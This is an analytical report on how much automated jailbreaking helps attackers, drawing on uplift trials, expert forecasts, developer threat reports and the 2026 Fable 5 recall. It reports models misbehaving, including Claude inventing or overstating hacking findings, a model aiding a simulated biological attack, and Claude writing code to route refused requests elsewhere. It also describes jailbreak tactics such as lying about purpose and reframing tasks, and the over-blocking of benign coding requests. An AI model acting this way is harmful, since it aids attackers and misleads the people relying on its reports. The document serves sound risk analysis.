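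### Biology on a computer

AI helps novices far more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one longer task, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

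Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of questions that allowed a comparison. But the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have made the novices look better than they were. The AI models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices apparently ignored good answers or asked poor questions.

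Unlike Active Site, these researchers left the models' safeguards on. Even so, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse. A jailbreak would have added little for questions like these, because ordinary access was nearly enough. This may no longer be true of the best-defended models. Only 11% of the participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter safety measures than its earlier models, and safeguards on biology have improved a lot since.

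The fourfold gain on a computer and the 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory come from different people doing different tasks, so the ratio between them means little. But the gap is large enough to suggest that someone who reads only test scores will overestimate how much a jailbreak helps a novice.

The smaller trials provide weaker evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a complex procedure using either ChatGPT o1 and the internet or the internet alone. The pilot was too small to produce a statistically significant result. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, covers a trial in which people wrote virology protocols. Those who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and nobody produced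 a complete protocol. Those who used Opus 4.5 made 5.6, fewer than with the newer Opus 4.6, so differences of about one error may be noise.

### Hacking trials

The first large trial of AI help with hacking found no statistically significant gain, although one might expect a jailbreak to help novices more with hacking than with work that has a laboratory stage. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools. The challenges included breaking into operating systems and finding and exploiting software flaws. Participants almost never solved the harder ones, even with AI.

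Within months, RAND's next study reached a very different conclusion. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people and found that the AI of April 2026 made hacking much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, including to people without special expertise. In the earlier trial, a person still had to understand the model's advice and apply it. An agent runs the commands itself, reads the results and tries something else, so the user's lack of skill matters much less.

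Novices don't always benefit from agents, however. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition with 36 challenges. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reported large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less-skilled ones. The comparison wasn't randomized, so the teams that used agents may have differed from the others in many ways, but the result suggests that operating an agent well still took skill in early 2026.

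That skill may already matter less. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (December 2026) describes tests on a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the tests show roughly what the models could do after a complete jailbreak. A low-skill actor with such a jailbreak would need little else besides a target and an account that stays open.

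Evidence about novices therefore goes out of date much faster in hacking than in biology. A trial that ended in January 2026 measured how well people could use a chatbot's advice, but by December the best models could do the work without them.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

To use results from laboratory tasks to forecast deaths, researchers must estimate how many people would try, how many would finish and how far a disease would spread. No experiment can measure this, so researchers have asked experts to guess. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the risk that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that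 risk would change if AI reached certain abilities.

The median expert put the annual risk of an event that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments, and the generalists gave similar answers. The increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

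Most participants thought that AI would not pass this test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched the top team in April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%, but that estimate may reflect more than the test result. An expert asked to imagine that AI matches virologists by early 2026 may also picture much faster progress in general, and raise the estimate partly for that reason.

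A later survey by the same institute casts doubt on the high figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after the o3 result was public. The respondents' median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though this survey counted a broader set of outbreaks, including those that caused $1 trillion in damage without killing 100,000 people. The two panels had different members, so the second may have been less worried to begin with. Another possible explanation is that experts overestimate how much a new ability will alarm them.

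### How the trial's results moved the forecasts

Parry and colleagues also asked their panel to predict the results of the Active Site trial. The table gives each group's median forecast for the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
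| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between groups are uncertain, but the panel as a whole clearly expected AI to help more than it did.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. This modest response to a surprising result was probably sensible, given how few participants in either group completed the tasks.

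The panel's answers to hypothetical questions help to explain why the risk forecasts moved so little. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet-only group, the median risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Suppose that some fraction x of the risk grows in proportion to novices' success and the rest doesn't change. A fivefold increase in success then gives

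0.3 × (1 + 4x) = 0.7

so x is about a third. The 50% case, a tenfold increase, gives 37%. On this rough reading, the forecasters thought that about two-thirds of the risk had little to do with novices. It could come from laboratory accidents, which the survey also counted, or from states and trained scientists. Medians don't have to obey arithmetic like this, but the two answers agree surprisingly well.

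The panel expected progress to be slow. Its median forecast was that, if the trial were repeated with newer models, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasters gave a figure between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, which is closer agreement than the evidence justifies, since chance alone could easily move the result of a 77-person group by three percentage points. One reason to expect a higher number is that Rodriguez and colleagues found errors in the old models' advice, and another is that the earlier panel's forecast about the virology test was wrong by five years or more.

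### When only the AI safeguards fail

Experts in the first survey also estimated how much protective measures would reduce the risk. They put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. With two measures in place, they lowered it to 0.4%, close to the original 0.3%. One measure would require frontier models to be proprietary and have safeguards against jailbreaking. The other would require by law that companies that make DNA and similar molecules screen their customers and orders.

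A company that screens orders checks who is buying and whether the sequence resembles part of a dangerous organism, and it can refuse the order. Someone who has jailbroken an AI model still has to pass this check or find another source. The Active Site trial didn't test this barrier because the organisers supplied the materials.

Automated jailbreaking would defeat the first measure and leave the second, screening, in place. The 0.4% figure is for both measures together, so from that figure alone we can infer only that the risk with screening alone should lie between 0.4% and 1.25%. The exact value depends on how much each measure reduces the risk. AI raises the risk by 0.95 percentage points in this scenario, and the two measures together leave only 0.1 points of that increase. The table shows three invented ways of dividing the reduction between the measures, assuming that each removes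 a fixed share of whatever added risk the other leaves.

| Added risk that screening alone removes | Added risk that AI safeguards alone remove | Annual risk if only screening works |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | 0.49% |
| 68% | 68% | 0.61% |
| 30% | 85% | 0.97% |

If AI safeguards and screening are equally effective, losing the safeguards raises the risk by about half, from 0.4% to 0.61%. If screening is weak, the risk more than doubles. Work on screening is therefore most valuable to people who expect jailbreaking to become easy.

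The experts' scenario also included stricter measures than those in place in late 2026. Developers still release strong open-weight models, which the first measure would have ruled out, and jailbreaks of some hosted models cost a few hundred dollars or less. The 0.4% forecast assumed safeguards that work, so it isn't evidence that today's safeguards would reduce the risk that much.

Screening of DNA synthesis orders also has gaps. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reported that the first serious bipartisan US bill to make it mandatory came only in spring 2026. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* treats model safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis as two critical choke points, but warns that screening orders against a list of known dangers will probably miss future threats designed with AI. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could design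 DNA that assembled correctly or DNA that evaded screening, but could not reliably design DNA that did both. A later model may be able to, and jailbreaking it would then weaken screening as well as bypass the model's safeguards.

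## What misuse of deployed models shows

Developers' reports on misusers they have caught and government warnings about attacks provide a growing record of how some attackers have used AI. In most of these cases, attackers apparently got help without an automated jailbreak. They lied to the model about their purpose, asked for things that looked harmless, or switched to a model with weaker safeguards.

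### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer systems. The company disclosed the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

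The hackers' software broke each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from studying a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. It based this estimate on the pace, number and pattern of requests, so the figure presumably leaves out the time the group spent building its software. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

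Claude's refusal training should have prevented all this. The hackers got past it by deceiving the model about who they were and what the work was for, and each task looked legitimate on its own. They devised this jailbreak themselves, and a group with this much money and skill had little need for software to automate it.

Anthropic noticed the campaign because it went on for so long. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. An automated jailbreak would have saved the hackers from having to deceive Claude themselves, but it wouldn't have made their activity harder to notice.

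Murray's (2025) *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* reports that many people in the security industry were underwhelmed because the AI's role was unclear. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* also reported doubts about how autonomous the operation was. One sceptic, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, asked why attackers get what they want from the models 90% of the time when everyone else gets flattery and stonewalling. This misreads the 80-90% figure, which is the share of the work the AI did, not how often the models complied. But the demand for evidence is fair, since Anthropic didn't publish the logs behind its estimate. It also told CyberScoop that it couldn't disclose everything that pointed to China.

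Anthropic's account is still plausible. CyberScoop notes that New York University researchers had already built a similar framework and used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Their work also suggests the spies could have managed without Claude.

### The criminal market for access

Attackers with fewer resources now run similar operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. In another, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. This may be true, but the activist also built custom attack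 tools with Claude's help, and outsiders can't easily tell how much skill that person started with.

These attackers went to a lot of trouble to get access to models. Customers of paid AI services often accidentally expose their API keys, the codes that let a program use the service, in public software. Thieves collect the keys and sell them through brokers to resellers, who use each key until it stops working. The activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

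A stolen API key has resale value and provides free computing power. It also makes the attacker's requests look like the owner's, which weakens account monitoring. The owner may send thousands of ordinary requests a day, so a few suspicious ones stand out less than they would on a new account. The developer may also hesitate to cut off a paying customer.

People who buy access still need a jailbreak, because their requests go through the model's refusals and classifiers. But bought access helps with an automated search for a jailbreak, which uses up accounts, because this market supplies them in bulk. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts.

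Anthropic's report covers the sale of access much more than the sale of jailbreaks. The closest thing in it to a commercial jailbreaking service is a platform for life scientists that sends a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Its customers get answers without anyone breaking Claude's safeguards.

Criminals who buy access also get cheated. One group advertised cheap Claude access, secretly passed customers' requests to a different model, and stole their login details. A low-skill actor who bought an automated jailbreaking tool would face similar risks and might not be able to tell whether the tool worked or whether the jailbroken model's answers were any good. These risks should limit the market somewhat, though sellers with good reputations could overcome them.

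Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds were used to make attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out for how well they orchestrated AI systems, and no longer for their technical skill. Automated jailbreaking wouldn't give users that ability, though publicly available attack software increasingly does.

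### The warnings of autumn 2026

In July 2026, a developer released ARTEX, a free program for testing the security of computer systems. It is an agentic offensive framework, in which the user sets a goal and an AI model divides it into steps, runs the tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. Attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

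On November 13, the FBI warned that people with "minimal technical expertise" could use ARTEX to run complex operations against many targets at once, in an alert reprinted by JC Post (*FBI warning*, 2026). In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, criminals stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. But many attackers were not novices. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike each linked ARTEX to a China-based hacking group. One of the groups targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine. A success rate of under 5% can still be worthwhile when software makes the attempts.

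On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to frameworks like ARTEX, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools did only what a typical attacker could already do. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more thorough, but also noisy, which made them easy to detect. The agency thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

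The evidence for this rise is recent. At the start of November, British officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

On December 5, the FBI broadened its warning from ARTEX to the whole class of software. It said in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI.) Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no culprits and announced no arrests. The US cybersecurity agency CISA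 said it had responded to "numerous" incidents, but didn't distinguish attempts from successful break-ins.

Jailbreaking plays little part in the NCSC's explanation. Attackers who run an open-weight model don't need a jailbreak. Those who buy resold access to a hosted model do face its safeguards, but a criminal's request to look for known flaws in a network is much like a security tester's. Automated jailbreaking would therefore have added little to most of these attacks, unless it gave the attackers access to a much better model.

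ARTEX also shows how hard it would be to withdraw an automated jailbreaking tool once released. The developer took the program down on October 8 after reports of abuse. One count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June 1 and November 24, and 90% of them first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, but the takedown didn't stop the software from spreading. A jailbreaking tool would differ in that developers of hosted models could study the public code and defend against it.

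### Biology, weapons and deception

Anthropic's report includes five cases involving potentially dangerous biology. The users were working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and the company doesn't claim they intended harm. The cases are better evidence of how people react to safeguards than of attempted attacks.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to the platform that redirects refused questions and banned the associated accounts. The operator regained access within days and modified the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developer presented it as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

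Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the models' help was mainly clerical. A jailbreak of a stronger model would have given the researcher more substantial help.

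Automated jailbreaking would have made little or no difference in the other three cases. A customer of an illicit reseller had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour, and the classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two researchers working on toxins also met few obstacles. Anthropic designed its classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new molecules that could become either medicines or poisons. The company now argues that it can safely offer the most advanced biology capabilities only to vetted users.

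Harmless-looking requests are common in other fields too. One user had Claude collect prices and write to suppliers in order to buy restricted goods for Russian government and defence customers, but each request was mundane on its own. A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, because the instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app.

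Refusals limited a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the operator attributed claims to anonymous sources instead. Naming those people could have led the security forces to act against them. A jailbreak might have made Claude comply, but the operation got most of what it wanted without one.

None of the seven types of misuse in Anthropic's report involves a lone attacker planning violence. The closest evidence is a February 2026 test in which staff at the safety company Alice posed as lone attackers and tried to get help with explosives and biological weapons from several leading models, using only conversation and persuasion. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) describes one 54-page session in which a model helped with every stage of a biological attack. Experts with doctorates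 checked the answers for accuracy and danger. The paper gives no overall success rate, so it is unclear how often such failures happened. The test also can't show whether a real attacker would have known what to ask or been able to follow the advice.

### The substitution argument

If an attacker can get nearly the same help somewhere else, jailbreaking the best model adds only the difference. Let H be the expected harm an attacker can do with a given tool. Automated jailbreaking then adds

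H(best model, jailbroken automatically) − H(best alternative)

The alternative could be an open-weight model, a hosted model with weak safeguards, the best model used only for requests it will answer without a jailbreak, a jailbreak made by hand, or no AI at all.

The earlier hypothetical case of 1,000 attempts shows how much attackers' alternatives matter. The task takes 300 hours without AI and 100 with the best model, plus one hour to jailbreak the model automatically or 150 to do it by hand. Suppose attackers can also use an open-weight model, with setup time included in the hours below.

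| Hours needed with the open-weight model | People who finish without automated jailbreaking | People who finish with it | Added by automated jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (no help) | 82 | 364 | 282 |
| 200 | 135 | 364 | 229 |
| 120 | 301 | 364 | 63 |
| 100 (as good as the best model) | 368 | 368 | 0 |

As the open-weight model improves, more people finish in total, but automated jailbreaking accounts for fewer of them. A small number in the last column can therefore mean that many people already finish using the open-weight model.

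The difference is small for most of the hacking that the NCSC described, because cheap models are good enough to find known weaknesses quickly. It can be very large near the limit of what AI can do. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra passed the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If an attacker's best alternative was about as good as GPT-5.6 Sol, jailbreaking either newer model could let them succeed against a similar network when they would otherwise certainly fail. The difference is zero for tasks that even the best model can't help with.

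The institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind, which is roughly how long a task stays beyond them once the best models can do it. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.3 months, as METR found, the best model can handle tasks about 1.9 to 3.6 times as long as the best open one can. For any particular task, automated jailbreaking brings misuse forward by four to eight months and adds nothing after that. But the best models will have improved by then, so there will be new tasks that only they can do.

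If open models lagged frontier models by only two months, jailbreaking would matter less, and defenders would have less time to prepare for each new capability. Distillation may be shortening this lag. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which used such exchanges to help train its Qwen models. Anthropic notes that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities but doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards.

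Klempner gives two reasons to protect the best models even though open ones exist. Open models lag furthest behind on the hardest tasks, which probably include many of the most harmful ones. Switching to an open model also takes effort, and Klempner cites a pattern in which about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort doubles.

Under the rule, having to switch to an open model deters many attackers from short projects but few from long ones. If setting up an open model takes ten hours, it doubles the effort of a ten-hour project and deters half the attackers. It adds only a tenth to the effort of a 100-hour project and deters about 9% of them. Klempner suggests that switching alone is enough to double the effort of an attack, but this seems too high for a long project, especially if the attacker can download a copy that someone else has already stripped of its refusals.

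Attackers' behaviour suggests they don't think open models are as good as hosted ones. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, all without success. The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases went to considerable trouble to use Claude from countries where it isn't available. However, criminals also want stolen access for the free computing and cover it provides, so their effort to get it overstates how much better they think hosted models are.

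Substitution is also a poor excuse for weak safeguards. Suppose two equally capable hosted models are both easy to jailbreak. Securing both would prevent harm, but securing only one would not, because attackers would switch to the other. Each developer could then use the other's weak safeguards to justify its own. DeepSeek's weak safeguards therefore reduce how much harm other developers can prevent with strong ones, at least for tasks that DeepSeek's models can do.

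### Misuse that never reaches a threat report

Developers can report only the misuse they detect, and a good jailbreak makes detection less likely. Suppose 100 attackers use jailbreaks and another 100 lie to the model. If the developer catches 10 of the jailbreakers and 50 of the liars, jailbreaking would appear to account for a sixth of the misuse when it accounted for half. The rarity of sophisticated jailbreaks in threat reports is therefore weak evidence that they are rare in practice.

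Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that it publishes the most notable and novel cases it has found rather than typical ones, so its cases probably make the average misuser seem more capable than they are. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions of concern, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Developers also have commercial reasons to present themselves as vigilant and to emphasise cases in which their safeguards worked, but Anthropic has published several cases that reflect badly on its safeguards.

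No developer can see all of an attack that uses several models. Anthropic sees what people do with Claude but not what they do with an open-weight model on their own computers, so its reports make hosted models look more important to attackers than they are. Agencies such as the NCSC see the damage to victims but often can't tell which model the attacker used or whether anyone jailbroke it. Finding out would require matching a victim's records with a developer's, which is possible only if the attacker used a hosted model and the developer kept the requests.

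Estimates of uplift from real misuse are also less reliable than estimates from trials, because there is no comparison group. Anthropic can count the organisations that the French-speaking activist broke into, but it has to guess how many the activist would have broken into without Claude.

Skilled attackers may also be saving their jailbreaks. The timing model for jailbreaks suggests that someone whose jailbreak will last a long time should keep it for a more capable model. Among the cases Anthropic reported, the only misuse of Claude Fable or Mythos-class models was one case of distillation. Anthropic's safeguards may have deterred attackers or sent them elsewhere, as they did with the bird flu researcher. But the report covers activity only up to August, less than three months after Fable 5's launch, and Anthropic would have found no misuse by an attacker who was saving a jailbreak for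 later.

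## The recall of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, an AI model already on general release, because of a jailbreak, although nobody had reported any harm. Three days after the model's launch, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw it from all users, who regained access on July 1. The government and Anthropic had about a day to decide how serious the jailbreak was, and they disagreed.

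### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for trusted partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government hadn't objected. On Thursday night, Amazon called officials to share a report on how its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

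Accounts of Friday differ. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate, as IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. Both accounts could be true, since the talks had begun early that morning.

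At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence, effective immediately, to give any foreign national access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off by about 10 p.m.

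Mythos 5 came back first, on June 26, when Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use it again but reserved the right to change the list at any time (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

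### The government's and Amazon's accounts

According to CyberScoop, the government reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. A White House official said the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had "proof" (Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*). Another official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The government was therefore less worried about what Amazon's researchers had obtained than about what else others might obtain by getting past the same safeguards.

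Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. He also said that this kind of letter didn't require a review by other departments.

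Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after the recall and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the government had judged inadequate. But CAISI may have reached this view only after June 12, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the company had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the episode. On this account, the government imposed the controls more because Anthropic responded slowly than because its safeguard was weak.

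Two other possible motives make the case harder to interpret. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it, although Sacks denied any connection. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a worry that a Chinese organisation had got hold of Mythos. Export controls suit that problem better than they suit a jailbreak, because restricting access by nationality doesn't stop an American criminal from jailbreaking a model.

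Amazon said very little. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. A purely commercial motive is less likely because Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had a lot to lose from a recall. But Kahn (2026) notes in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic.

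### Whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers gave several models code with security flaws, some already public and some planted for the test. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it cooperated when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

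Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, since defenders need models to find flaws, repair them and check the repairs. She compares the order to a 2013 change in international export rules that accidentally restricted defensive security work. She spent years helping to renegotiate those rules.

Anthropic argued in its defence that the jailbreak added nothing to what attackers already had. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight weaker models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

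This is good evidence about the output in Amazon's report, but it doesn't show how much more the technique could have unlocked. If the researchers tested only flaws that weaker models can find, their results can't show whether Fable 5 would also have found flaws that only a Mythos-level model can. A better test would have applied the technique to code with flaws that are much harder to find, then compared Fable 5's results with Mythos 5's. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it hasn't described such a test.

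The government was therefore judging the fact that somebody had bypassed some of the safeguards on the world's most capable model, while Anthropic was judging the jailbreak's output, which any attacker could get elsewhere. The government's approach would condemn every very capable model, because no developer can rule out narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic's could miss a serious weakness if its first public demonstration happened to be trivial.

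Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, and Anthropic had chosen her. According to Kahn, an unnamed source suggested to Axios that this choice had worsened the dispute because the administration considered her a "radical Democrat". A reviewer both sides had accepted beforehand might have settled the technical question in a day or two.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They argued that losing the models endangered defenders, and also that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The second claim weakens the first, because defenders lose little if other models are nearly as good. The first claim seems stronger for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at this work. The order took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, even though Amazon's report was about getting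 past safeguards that Mythos 5 mostly didn't have.

### The new classifier and its cost

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still give some information in the remaining cases, but not enough to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique. An automated attacker would try variations, and the figure doesn't measure how many of them the classifier would catch. The attacker could also retry until an attempt got through, though by Anthropic's account it would gain little from succeeding.

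The fix may also have done little to hinder attackers, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same flaws. The new classifier is useful only for stopping people from using the technique to find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

Harmless users paid for the change. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

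- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses, such as authorised test attacks, are normal work for security professionals. The classifiers should block these as well, until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction.
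- Benign uses include debugging and fixing known flaws. The classifiers aren't meant to block these, but sometimes do.

The safety margin covers much of the third category and some of the fourth. Users had complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive even before the recall, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish a false-positive rate.

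Even a low rate of wrongly blocked requests would be noticeable to programmers. Suppose the change wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of coding requests, and an agent makes 200 requests while writing a program. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one request goes to the weaker model. The user still gets an answer, which is much less disruptive than a refusal, but part of the work may be worse, and the user can't predict which part.

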